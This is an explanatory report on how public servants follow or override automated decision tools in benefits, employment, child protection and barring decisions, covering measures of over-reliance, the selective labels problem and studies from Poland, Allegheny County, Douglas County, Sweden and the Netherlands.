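# How public servants use automated decision tools: the effects of training and workload

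## What is the official supposed to do, and how can over-reliance be measured?

An automated decision tool is software that produces a score, recommendation, answer, summary or decision about a case before a public body. Agencies use such tools in child protection, employment services, benefits and policing. They usually leave the final decision to a caseworker, an official who decides individual cases or prepares the decisions. The caseworker can follow the tool or override it, which means reaching a final decision that differs from the tool's recommendation or what its score implied. Researchers study whether officials follow or override these tools, and whether they do so in the right cases. Research on this question in government is recent. *Public administration meets artificial intelligence*, a research agenda from a journal of behavioural public administration, observed that the field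 had studied human biases and data scientists had studied biased machines, but that the biases that arise between an official and an algorithm had received little attention.

### The tools and the person's job

Tools differ in how much of the decision they leave open. A risk score gives a number, such as an estimated chance that a child will come to harm, and the caseworker still has to work out what a 14 out of 20 calls for. A recommendation names the action to take. A flag for review picks out some cases for a person to examine and lets the others pass. More recent tools use the language models behind chatbots to write text, such as a drafted answer to an official's question about the rules or a summary of a case file. The UK Home Office uses both kinds of tool in every asylum decision, one to summarise the case and the other to search policy, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum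 Decisions*, an October 2026 investigation by the campaign group Open Rights Group.

A tool can shape a decision without recommending anything. The UK government's *Algorithmic transparency recording standard guidance for public sector bodies* gives the example of software that turns images into text. The software affects nobody's rights when it is used in an archive, but if an agency uses it to read paper application forms and it reads some kinds of handwriting poorly, some applicants may do worse than others.

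The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the UK benefit Universal Credit, is testing an AI model that identifies claims for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on 19 November that staff would make all the decisions, while researchers warned that some claimants could be at a disadvantage. The model still influences which claims staff review. A month earlier, the MP Ben Spencer had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals proved right, and how the rates varied by protected characteristic (a legal category such as race or disability). UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records the department's answer that it does not use AI or machine learning to refer claims directly for fraud investigation, so Spencer got no figures. That answer is compatible with the test because the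 reviews check whether claims at risk of being incorrect are accurate, rather than investigating fraud.

The second British example is a tool that summarises referrals to the Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS), which keeps the lists of people who may not work with children or vulnerable adults. Referrals are reports from employers and others about a person who may pose a risk. Almost 110,000 people are on the lists, according to the DBS's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026), which also mentions the tool's development. The tool is now in use, and Illingworth (2026), in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*, quotes extensively from the DBS's description of it in the government's register of algorithms. The software reads the evidence documents, produces a PDF of key points with a citation for each, and attaches the PDF when a caseworker first opens the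 case. This happens at triage, the first look at a referral, where a team of about 16 people handles some 1,200 cases a month, or about 75 each. The DBS tested the tool on fabricated data, then on 15 redacted training cases, and then on roughly 140 real ones. According to Illingworth, nobody has published a figure for its accuracy. According to the official description, triage caseworkers still review the evidence and make every decision.

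Agencies keep an official involved partly because the law in some places requires it, and partly because of the nature of the tools. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by members of both Houses of the UK Parliament, described systems whose results nobody can readily explain, and whose speed and scale of use mean that harm can reach many people quickly. A caseworker who examines each case can, in principle, stop a bad output before it reaches the person concerned, and can give reasons that a claimant can contest. The caseworker may also have information that the software lacks, such as the tone of a phone call or a letter that arrived yesterday. Some decisions also need discretion, which is the freedom to choose within the rules. The Disclosure and Barring Service, for example, describes its caseworkers' judgements as often finely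 balanced.

Departments also cite the official's involvement when someone questions a tool. In a 2025 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*, the Department for Work and Pensions listed "meaningful human input" among its safeguards. Human oversight, in which people check, correct or stop a tool, works as a safeguard only if officials can tell good output from bad and act on that judgement.

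### Over-reliance and its relatives

Over-reliance means following the tool when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Older research on automation called these failures misuse and disuse. Both are behaviours rather than attitudes, a point that Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) take from earlier research in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. Trust is an attitude, and it has only a loose influence on behaviour. An official may think poorly of a tool and follow it anyway because doing so saves time. If the tool is wrong, the official has over-relied on it, even if he would have reported low trust in a survey.

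Under this definition, whether an official over-relied on the tool depends on the right answer, which the official did not have. An official who always follows a tool that is right 99 times in 100 will over-rely in about one case in a hundred, even though following it may have been sensible every time. A count of over-reliance is therefore a count of the tool's errors that officials accepted. Showing that they should have caught those errors requires further evidence.

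One explanation for such errors is automation bias, a tendency to defer to automated output and so miss or discount evidence against it. Officials can have this tendency even when the tool makes no mistakes. They can also make the same errors for other reasons, such as when they see the problem but follow the tool because arguing would take an hour. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to avoid a tool even when its record is good.

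Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype or prior belief about the person concerned. Suppose a tool flags two claimants on equally good grounds. The caseworker accepts the flag against the one whose neighbourhood he associates with fraud, and looks for an innocent explanation for the other. This pattern is harder to see in totals. If he overrides 1 per cent of flags in one group and 9 per cent in another of the same size, his overall rate is an unremarkable 5 per cent.

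Officials can also make two kinds of error when using a tool, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the other. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when a caseworker follows the tool's recommendation to stop a payment and the claimant was entitled to the money. An error of omission is missing a problem because the tool did not point to it. Ibrahim and colleagues note that researchers often describe over-reliance as commission. A doubtful official can at least question a wrong recommendation, but has no such prompt when the tool misses a problem.

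The DBS tool shows why this matters for summaries. Its safeguards include automated checks that each statement follows from the passages the software retrieved. As Illingworth reads the official description, none of these checks tests whether the software retrieved the right passages. A summary could miss a page of the referral and still pass every check, with every citation correct. The case might then stop at triage because nothing in the summary suggested sending it on. This argument is based on the tool's design, not on an observed failure. The DBS responds that caseworkers must review the source material and that the agency checks a sample of the work. Illingworth replies that the remedies for over-reliance are mostly instructions to the caseworker, who will discover an omission only by reading the source pages, about three or four cases' worth a day.

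When a tool flags cases for review, an omission may not be the official's error. If the model does not flag an incorrect benefit claim and no other check catches it, no caseworker opens the claim.

### Why an override rate settles little

The override rate, the share of all cases in which the official overrides the tool, is the easiest figure for an agency to collect, but it is a poor measure of over-reliance. Managers may read a low rate as a sign of rubber-stamping and a high one as a sign of independence. The following invented example shows why both readings are unreliable.

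A tool makes yes-or-no recommendations in 1,000 cases and is wrong in 100 of them. Two officials each override it 50 times, but Official A overrides only wrong recommendations, while Official B overrides at random. Since one recommendation in ten is wrong, B's 50 overrides will on average correct 5 errors and reverse 45 correct recommendations.

| | Tool alone | Official A | Official B |
|---|---|---|---|
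| Override rate | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 0 | 50 | 5 |
| Right recommendations spoiled | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Errors at the end | 100 | 50 | 140 |

A and B both agree with the tool 95 per cent of the time and override it equally often. But A halves the errors, while B leaves the public worse off than if the software had decided alone.

The arithmetic is general for yes-or-no decisions:

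final errors = tool's errors − wrong recommendations overridden + right recommendations overridden

Overriding therefore reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the overridden recommendations were wrong. This is hard to achieve with a tool that is right nine times in ten, because an official who can't tell wrong recommendations from right ones will be right in only one override out of ten. A helped a great deal but still over-relied on the tool, accepting 50 of the 100 wrong recommendations. B accepted 95 of the wrong recommendations and rejected 45 of the 900 right ones, and so both over-relied and under-relied on it.

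Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, but agencies seldom see them that way. If each of B's overrides changed "no action" to a home visit, and missing a child in danger is ten times as bad as a needless visit, then B's 5 catches make up for 50 needless visits. B caused 45, so even random overriding does slightly better than following the tool. Anyone judging an official's overrides therefore has to say first which mistakes matter most.

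### Measures that need a first opinion

Experimenters usually want to know more than whether the final decision was right. They want to know what the advice did to it, so they ask for a judgement before showing the advice and another one afterwards. The oldest measure of this sort is the weight of advice, for judgements on a numerical scale:

weight of advice = (final judgement − first judgement) ÷ (advice − first judgement)

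If a caseworker puts a family's risk at 40 out of 100, sees a score of 80 and settles on 50, she has moved 10 of the 40 points towards the advice, giving it a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it. The weight is undefined when her first judgement and the advice are the same. It also does not measure whether the advice was good, so a weight of 1 can reflect either sound judgement or uncritical deference.

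For yes-or-no decisions, the corresponding figure is the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the tool's answer. It has the same weakness. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review 22 experiments and conclude that neither switching nor agreement can show whether reliance was appropriate, because neither accounts for whether the advice was correct.

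A pair of measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023 deals with this by splitting the disagreements according to who was right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a study of how people's view of their own competence affects their use of AI advice, gives the formulas:

relative AI reliance = positive AI reliance ÷ (positive AI reliance + negative self-reliance)

relative self-reliance = positive self-reliance ÷ (positive self-reliance + negative AI reliance)

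Each term is a count of cases. For example, a caseworker might first decide 1,000 cases alone and get 800 right. She then sees a tool's recommendations, which are wrong in 100 of the cases. She and the tool disagree in 220 cases, and the tool is right in 160 of those.

| Her first decision | The tool | Her final decision | Name of the count | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | positive AI reliance | 120 |
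| wrong | right | wrong | negative self-reliance | 40 |
| right | wrong | right | positive self-reliance | 24 |
| right | wrong | wrong | negative AI reliance | 36 |

Her relative AI reliance is 120 ÷ 160, or 0.75, so she usually switched to the tool's answer when it was right and her first answer was wrong. Her relative self-reliance is 24 ÷ 60, or 0.40, so she kept her first answer less than half the time when it was right and the tool was wrong. Both numbers are necessary because a person who always follows the tool scores 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance, while a person who never follows it scores the reverse.

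In 40 further cases, the tool's advice confirmed a mistake she had already made. Neither formula counts these cases, because she and the tool agreed. A simple count of over-reliance includes them if she lets the mistakes stand. Together with the 36 cases in which she gave way, they bring the count to 76 of the tool's 100 wrong recommendations. Her final total is 116 errors, far fewer than the 200 she would have made alone but slightly more than the tool's 100. Which of these figures should concern her manager depends on whether the aim is to improve the caseworker or to catch the tool's mistakes.

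A more basic obstacle in a working office is that there is seldom a first opinion to compare with the final decision. The DBS summary is attached from the moment the caseworker opens the file, so there is no record of what she would have thought without it. Experiments can obtain a first opinion by asking for a decision before showing the advice, as 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis examined did. But 20 of the 22 used lay people or crowd workers instead of practitioners, and about a third simulated the AI. Asking for a decision first may also change how much people rely on the advice, because anyone who has committed to an answer has already thought about the case.

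### The outcome nobody sees

All these measures require knowing the right answer, except the weight of advice and the rates of agreement and switching. Experimenters design their studies so that they know it. An agency often has to wait to see what happens, and its own decisions determine which outcomes it can observe. Statisticians call this second difficulty the selective labels problem, where a label is the recorded outcome used as the right answer. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) defines it as the lack of observed outcomes under one of the possible decisions.

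The standard example is bail, which *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) works through. A tool predicts whether a defendant will fail to appear in court or commit a new offence if released. The judge sets bail, and the defendant pays it or stays in jail. If the defendant stays in jail, nobody can learn whether they would have come back to court, so if the tool had advised release, no later event can show whether the judge was right to overrule it. The same problem arises wherever an early decision screens people in or out. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes it for child maltreatment hotlines, where an agency observes the outcome only for the calls it investigates.

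A hotline example, again invented, shows how this affects a judgement about overrides. A tool recommends investigating 200 calls. The screeners override it in 50 and close those cases. Investigators look into the other 150 and find maltreatment in 60. From these data, the number of correct overrides could be anything from 0 to 50. If the closed cases resembled the investigated ones, 40 per cent of them, or 20, involved maltreatment, and 30 of the overrides were right. But the screeners presumably had a reason for closing those calls. Perhaps they knew the caller had a grudge that was not recorded in the tool's data, in which case more than 30 overrides were right. Perhaps they closed cases because the family sounded respectable, and then the number could be lower.

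*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) defines the recorded outcome as Y = ZY*, where Y* is the true outcome and Z is 1 if the decision lets anyone observe it and 0 if not. When Z is 0, Y is also 0, so an analyst who ignores Z will count every unobserved case as harmless. The paper gives exact results if two conditions hold. Among cases with the same recorded details, the official's choice must be unrelated to the true outcome, and every type of case must have some chance of being observed. The first condition can fail if the official acts on information that the software lacks, yet having such information is one of the main reasons to involve an official. When that condition fails, the paper offers only a range of possible answers, and only for certain ways of weighing errors.

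Even observed outcomes can mislead because, as *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out, many official decisions are attempts to prevent what the tool predicts. If a social worker acts on a high score by visiting and arranging help, and the child comes to no harm, the file doesn't show whether the score was a false alarm or the visit worked.

Over-reliance on reassuring output is also the kind that agencies are least likely to detect. If a screener overrides advice to close a case and sends an investigator, the result shows whether she was right, but if she accepts the advice, usually nobody finds out. Illingworth fears that a summary with a missing page could cause this kind of over-reliance. The Disclosure and Barring Service reports that 99.94 per cent of its barring closures met its quality standard in 2025-26, while the summary tool was still in development. The measure counts only errors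 that have come to light, in closed cases whose outcome the agency later deems incorrect. People on the barred lists can expose errors by appealing, and 268 appeals came in that year, but a person whom a caseworker wrongly cleared at triage has no reason to complain.

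## How often do officials overrule the tool, and are they right to?

Agency records show that officials overrule tools at very different rates. In the early years of a Polish employment tool, clerks changed fewer than 6 in every 1,000 of the categories it assigned to unemployed people. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child protection hotline staff overruled about a third of their tool's strongest recommendations. To find out whether officials are right to overrule a tool, researchers have had to rely on chance events. In Allegheny, a software fault displayed wrong scores, and in Sweden, a booking system assigned jobseekers to caseworkers almost at random.

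### Why Polish clerks almost never changed a category

Poland's job centres began using the tool in 2014 to sort unemployed people into three "profiles", which determined what help each person could apply for. As Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the software scored the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers, such as age, sex and education, came from existing records, and the clerk entered the other sixteen during an interview. The second profile gave access to the widest range of services. People in the third profile, about a third of the unemployed, could not use any of the regular programmes, and job centres hardly ever ran the special ones meant for them. Unemployed people had no procedure for appealing against their profile, but the clerk could change it, which made the clerk the main check on the tool.

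Clerks accepted the automatic profile in 99.4 per cent of cases, according to the figure that writers usually quote. Delobelle, Scott and colleagues, in *Time to Question if We Should*, an account of a 2020 workshop on employment tools, take it from a 2015 report published by Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report that clerks altered 0.58 per cent of profiles, which is almost certainly the same count. Their source is a 2015 letter from the labour ministry to the heads of job centres. According to the same letter, 49.3 per cent of clerks had changed a profile at least once, but they did so very rarely. The share of altered profiles may have risen later, although it stayed below 4 per cent.

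In a government evaluation of Poland's profiling tool, 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted it changed, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article on the decision to abolish the system. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found clerks who were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to overrule it, and traced the reluctance to policy and to conditions in each office. To change a profile, a clerk had to type a justification, and the software warned that it recorded every change. AlgorithmWatch adds that clerks lacked time and feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each clerk responsible for this work, and that December the average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes.

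Delobelle and colleagues report that some clerks accepted profiles they knew were wrong. These clerks over-relied on the tool, but not because of automation bias, since they had seen the problem. Teaching them to spot errors would have changed little as long as correcting an error took time they did not have and left a record they might have to defend.

The 0.58 per cent also leaves out much of the clerks' influence, because they controlled most of what went into the calculation. One question, about why the person found it difficult to take up work, had 22 possible answers. None covered homelessness or a criminal record, although clerks regularly heard both. Clerks told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in interviews that they coped in several ways. One was to tick the nearest answer, such as "too much competition" for a person whose only problem was having no address. Another was to make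 sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. The unemployed person couldn't see the list of answers or what the clerk had ticked. A clerk who picks answers to reach the profile she wants has in effect overruled the tool, but the system records that she agreed with it.

It is hard to say how many of the accepted profiles were wrong, because the system had no clear standard for a correct one. The law required help "appropriate" to a person's needs. Internal ministry papers show that officials instead tuned the scoring to divide the unemployed in planned proportions, at first 20, 60 and 20 per cent, without estimating anyone's chances of finding work. A profile could be plainly unsuitable for a person, but nobody could check it against a later outcome because it did not predict one. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government,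 should have specified the data the tool used, and the government then decided to abolish profiling by December 2019.

### Officials who went their own way

Hotline staff in Allegheny County decide whether to screen in a call, which means sending it for investigation, or to screen it out. From August 2016 the county gave them a risk score between 1 and 20, calculated from public records on the family. The score combined two predictions, one that the child would be placed outside the home and one that somebody would report the child again. If the placement score reached 18 for any child in the case, the tool labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in", but staff could still screen it out with a supervisor's approval.

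The county later discovered that certain database queries had been returning zeros instead of real data, which made some of the scores shown to staff wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault as a natural experiment. They recalculated the score that the model should have produced for each call and compared it with the one that staff had seen. They excluded calls that the county was legally required to investigate and calls about families already under investigation, which left 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction. Most of the errors were small, but some were large enough to add or remove the mandatory label.

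The staff were certainly using the tool. They screened in about 45 per cent of calls both before and after it arrived, probably because the county investigates as many cases as it can afford, but they chose different ones. Among calls whose recalculated score met the mandatory threshold, the share they screened in rose from 58 to 71 per cent. If they had simply followed the number on the screen, a wrong score would have had the same effect as a right one. It did not:

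| What staff saw | Share they screened in |
|---|---|
| Mandatory label, all cases | 66% |
| Mandatory label, shown by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11–15, when the score should have been higher | almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15, all other cases | around 30% |

Staff were much better at overruling scores that were too low than scores that were too high. When a score of 11 to 15 understated the risk, they were about twice as likely to send an investigator as in other cases with the same score. Among calls that deserved the mandatory label, they sent an investigator for roughly the same share whatever the tool displayed, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low. Scores that were too high made a clear difference only at the top of the scale, where staff sent an investigator for 57 per cent of the calls wrongly labelled mandatory. Some of those decisions may have been correct,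 because the score was only one consideration and the caller might have described something alarming.

The recalculated score is only a prediction, so a decision that agrees with it is not necessarily right. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore looked at what investigators did next. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose risk the score had understated, and for 15 per cent of the others. This supports the staff's choices, but it covers only the calls they screened in.

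These results don't show that staff noticed the scores were wrong. Staff could see the family's correct history in the county's data system, and they had learned to screen calls before there was a score. A screener who read the history and decided with little attention to the score would have produced much the same results. The fault was also less likely than most to cause bad decisions, because the missing facts were available on another screen. Staff don't have that protection when a model is wrong for a reason that appears in no record. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool's arrival, who never learned to work without it, would do as well.

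Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports of maltreatment soon after the county introduced a similar 20-point tool. The county had randomly assigned some of the teams to see the score. It told them to discuss each report first, then look at the score and take it into account in their final decision.

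Caseworkers welcomed scores that agreed with their own judgement, and Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned one. Scores in the middle of the scale annoyed them and did not help them decide whether to investigate. "That's a very neutral number for me," one said of a 12. The screen also showed how often children with each score were later placed outside the home, which was under 5 per cent for scores below 9 and 35 per cent for a score of 20. Teams could have used those percentages to set a threshold for investigating, but none did, and caseworkers talked only about the score.

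Caseworkers talked longest when they disagreed with the tool, mostly about what was wrong with it. They argued that it gave too much weight to old events or to particular risks such as alcohol, and that it left out the family's present circumstances. They were partly right, since the score drew on 460 pieces of historical data and nothing from the report that had just come in. But they also attributed high scores to parents' criminal records, which the tool did not use. They had received three hours of training, and several admitted that they did not know where the scores came from.

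Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which the score changed the decision. In both, the team had meant to screen the report out but decided that somebody should look further after seeing a high score (16 in one case and 20 in the other). Across the transcripts, the score was not significantly associated with the decision, but the sample is too small to rule out that the odds of an investigation are about three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1.

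These caseworkers relied very little on the tool, but the transcripts do not record what happened to the children, so it is unknown whether they should have relied on it more. The procedure may also have contributed to the low reliance. Teams saw the score only after their members had agreed on an answer in front of one another, and the quickest way to deal with a conflicting score was to explain it away.

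### Did overriding help? The Swedish test

The most thorough test of whether overrides improve decisions is *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025), a working paper on the Swedish Public Employment Service. It examines 130,705 decisions that 892 caseworkers made about people who became unemployed in 2022. An algorithm predicted each person's chance of finding work within six months, then recommended either independent search (looking for work largely on their own) or a programme such as coaching or training. The caseworker saw the recommendation but not the score behind it, met the jobseeker remotely and made the final decision.

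Caseworkers overrode 13.5 per cent of recommendations overall, including 9.3 per cent of those to search independently and 53.7 per cent of those to join a programme. The agency kept no direct record of the final assignment, so Rambjer had to infer many assignments from whether the person started a programme within three months. Part of the 53.7 per cent may therefore reflect delay or refusal rather than a caseworker's choice.

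Rambjer's comparison depends on how the agency booked meetings. Jobseekers picked a time slot without knowing whom they would meet, and the agency assigned the slots to caseworkers unsystematically, so each caseworker met a similar mix of people. She checked this and found that jobseekers' characteristics had almost no connection with how often their caseworker overrode the algorithm. If one caseworker's jobseekers did better than another's, the caseworkers' decisions were therefore the likely reason.

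She first asked whether programme places went to the people least likely to find work without one. If they did, the people left to search independently should find work at a high rate. This rate is her needs-based measure. For the caseworkers she could simply observe it. For the algorithm she had to estimate it, because some of the people it would have left to search independently had gone into programmes. This is the selective labels problem again, and she dealt with it in four steps:

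1. Take everyone whose score is above some threshold. These are the people an algorithm with that threshold would leave to search independently.
2. For each caseworker, calculate the share of these people who did search independently, and the share of those searchers who found work.
3. Draw a line through the caseworkers' results and extend it to the point where a caseworker would leave everyone in the group to search independently. The employment rate at that point is the estimate for the algorithm.
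4. Repeat this for many thresholds, so that each caseworker can be compared with an algorithm that sends the same share of people to search independently.

In symbols, the third step fits the line

M = β₀ + β₁(R − 1)

where R is the share of the group whom a caseworker left to search independently and M is the employment rate among them. When R is 1, the second term disappears and β₀ is the answer. Random assignment matters here because without it, caseworkers with a high R might simply have met more employable people.

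Among the people caseworkers left to search for work independently, the share who found full-time work within six months was 1.3 percentage points lower than in the group the algorithm would have chosen. Only 20 per cent of caseworkers did better than the algorithm. Compared with assigning people to programmes at random, the caseworkers did 0.5 percentage points better and the algorithm 1.8 points better.

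The algorithm was not hard to outperform. The agency put its accuracy at 68 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for random classification, and replaced it in 2023. Managers had also weakened it by adding cut-offs that favoured people who had been out of work for longer, which reduced its advantage over random assignment by about a percentage point. Without those cut-offs, the algorithm would have beaten random assignment by 2.8 points, and fewer than 5 per cent of caseworkers would have beaten it.

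The main weakness of the estimate is that it relies on extending the line beyond the data, since no caseworker left everyone to search independently. Rambjer also calculated the best and worst cases without assuming a line, but the range was too wide to show whether the caseworkers or the algorithm did better.

### When the official has a different goal

Officials who do poorly on the needs-based measure may still have used good judgement. The Swedish government wanted the agency both to give priority to people at high risk of long-term unemployment and to get more people into work. An invented example with two jobseekers and one programme place shows how those goals can conflict.

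| | Chance of work alone | Chance of work with the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30% | 32% |
| Erik | 60% | 80% |

The algorithm ranks people by their chance of finding work alone, so it gives the place to Anna. A caseworker who knows all four numbers and wants as many people in work as possible gives it to Erik. On average, her choice leads to 1.10 jobs (0.30 + 0.80), and the algorithm's to 0.92 (0.32 + 0.60). But the needs-based measure counts only the chance of the person left to search alone, which is 60 per cent for Erik under the algorithm's choice and 30 per cent for Anna under the caseworker's. By that measure the caseworker seems to predict badly, even though she knew everyone's chances exactly.

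Rambjer writes the value of giving someone a place as

value = α(1 − y₀) + (1 − α)γ

where y₀ is the person's chance of finding work alone, γ is the amount by which the programme raises it, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the policymaker puts on need. In the example, Anna should get the place if α is above 0.375 and Erik if it is below. The algorithm uses only y₀. Its ranking is right for every α between 0 and 1 only if programmes always help people more the worse their prospects are. Something like this holds for bail, where jail prevents the most offences among the defendants most likely to commit them. It is much less certain for job training.

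If this defence is right, caseworkers who gave less priority to need should have got more people into work. Rambjer compared jobseekers who happened to meet caseworkers with different override rates. Going from no overrides to the average rate went with a fall of 1.4 percentage points in the share of all jobseekers in full-time work after six months. Total earnings were about 3 per cent lower at both six and twelve months. By twelve months the difference in employment was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Programmes can keep people from job-hunting while they last, but Rambjer found that most of the six-month loss came from which people caseworkers chose for programmes, rather than how many. The benefits of some training may appear only after the period she could follow.

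Rambjer concludes that caseworkers were probably pursuing other goals and failing at them, and that bad prediction alone is unlikely to explain the results. She relies on cases in which a caseworker rejected a programme because the jobseeker had a good chance of finding work anyway. Those jobseekers did find work more often than average. But these cases made up only 502 of roughly 17,500 overrides, and all of them came from 47 caseworkers. Caseworkers can also predict better than chance and still predict worse than the algorithm. Different goals could plausibly explain part of the gap, but the data can't show how much.

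### Gaps between groups

A caseworker might also pursue fairness even if it makes predictions less accurate. Cheng and colleagues concluded in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) that workers made the tool's results less unequal between racial groups. Their research included interviews in which workers recalled how they had used the scores. Eiermann and colleagues used transcripts because such recollections differ from a record of the discussion itself.

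In Allegheny, De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions before and after the county adopted the tool. The share of Black children whom staff screened in fell slightly, and the share of white children rose slightly. Among calls that met the mandatory threshold, both shares rose, a little more for white children. The researchers found no sign that staff followed the tool more readily against Black families. These findings are compatible with those from comparing workers with the algorithm alone, because the two comparisons are different.

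Rambjer's Swedish study also measured the effect on employment. The algorithm recommended programmes to 16.1 per cent of immigrants and 6.6 per cent of people born in Sweden. By her measure, this gap was larger than the two groups' job prospects justified. Caseworkers assigned 15.3 per cent of immigrants and 12.7 per cent of natives, narrowing the gap almost entirely by giving natives more places. But natives who met caseworkers with high override rates were less likely to be in work six months later, so those who gained places do not seem to have benefited, at least in that time. She found no clear effect for immigrants, although the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a similar loss.

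### Which overrides help

The Swedish agency required caseworkers to give a reason whenever they rejected a recommendation for job search assistance, a programme of coaching and help with applications. Most typed the reason in their own words, and Rambjer read and classified the entries. She estimated that 55.6 per cent of jobseekers in general would find full-time work within six months without a programme, and compared this figure with the rate among the people left to search independently.

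| Reason for rejecting the programme | Jobseekers | Employment compared with the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Already working to some extent, or about to start a job | 1,164 | +23.5 points |
| Caseworker judged the chance of finding work to be high | 502 | +6.8 points |
| Already getting help from a body funded by employers and unions | 295 | −16.5 points |
| Sits on the board of a company | 448 | −17.5 points |
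| Declined the programme | 195 | −32.0 points |

The best overrides were based on a fact that the caseworker could check and the algorithm did not have. If a jobseeker mentions that they start a job next month, for example, any caseworker can see that they don't need help looking for one. Caseworkers' general impressions of a person's prospects were also informative, but much less so.

Among the groups at the bottom of the table, people on company boards did badly, but the agency's rules made them ineligible for the programme, so the caseworker had not misjudged their chances. People already getting help elsewhere were not really searching alone. The override is most likely to have harmed those who declined the programme. Caseworkers could have insisted, and fewer than a quarter of these people found full-time work within six months. The figures show that they needed help, but not that a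 programme they didn't want would have helped them.

An objection to a tool's score is more useful if it is specific to the case. In Douglas County, caseworkers often dismissed a score because it did not take the current report into account. That was true of every score the tool produced, so it could not help them decide which ones to reject. One team gave a better reason when it argued that a score was too high because it counted old allegations against a biological parent with whom the child did not stay overnight. This objection identified an input that was misleading for that child, and a colleague or supervisor could check it.

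The Swedish caseworkers who beat the algorithm on the needs-based measure had about the same length of service and pay as their colleagues, but they overrode the algorithm less often and left more people to search independently. Rambjer could say little about what they did differently when they sent somebody to a programme against the algorithm's advice. Most overrides, about 11,000, were of this kind, and the agency did not ask caseworkers to explain them.

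## Do officials notice when the tool is wrong?

Agency records show whether an official overrode a tool, but rarely whether the official had spotted an error or preferred their own view. Experiments can tell us more, because the researchers control the advice and either know the right answer or show participants evidence against the advice. The experiments with officials and benefits workers suggest that people do not defer to software just because it is software, but that they are poor at telling whether its advice is good.

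### The same advice from a machine and from a person

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, researchers in public administration, ran three survey experiments in the Netherlands about the employment of school teachers. The first two had 605 and 904 participants, all ordinary citizens, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. Participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with evidence that contradicted it. Some learned that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that human experts had.

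Without the human version, the results would have been hard to interpret. People who follow an algorithm's prediction despite contrary evidence may be deferring to the machine, or they may find the prediction more convincing than the evidence and would have followed it whoever gave it. When the advice is identical and only its source differs, any difference in how often people follow it must come from the source.

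Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no significant difference between the two versions in any of the three experiments. Participants showed no sign of automation bias in the sense of deferring more to a machine.

Participants in the Dutch study may still have relied too much on both sources. Suppose that 70 of 100 caseworkers accept a wrong prediction from software, and 70 of another 100 accept the same prediction from an expert. The acceptance rates are equal, but 140 caseworkers have acted on a wrong prediction, including 70 who relied too much on the software. The Dutch result is therefore fairly reassuring for an agency that replaces an expert's report with a score, but less so for one that gives a score to caseworkers who used to decide without advice.

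A survey also measures how people respond when they first encounter a tool. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warned that it was too early to dismiss automation bias, since officials might defer more as they got used to working with algorithms. Psychologists found the strongest evidence of this bias in fields such as aviation, where people had worked with reliable automation for years.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

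In the second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This pattern, called selective adherence, was about as strong for the experts' advice as for the algorithm's.

Selective adherence can make outcomes unequal even if the tool treats everyone alike, and an audit of the software alone would not detect the inequality. For example, a tool might wrongly predict poor performance for ten teachers from the majority and ten from a minority. If officials reject six of the wrong predictions about the majority teachers but only three of those about the minority teachers, the tool's errors will harm four majority teachers and seven minority teachers.

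The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had used an algorithm that produced discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants alert to discrimination and to bias in algorithms.

The scandal is a plausible explanation, but the experiment could not test it because everyone in the sample had lived through the scandal. The second and third experiments differed in both who took part and when. Civil servants may be less prone to selective adherence than other citizens at any time. They may also have given answers that looked respectable in the survey but decided differently at work. If the scandal was the reason, the effect could fade as people forget it.

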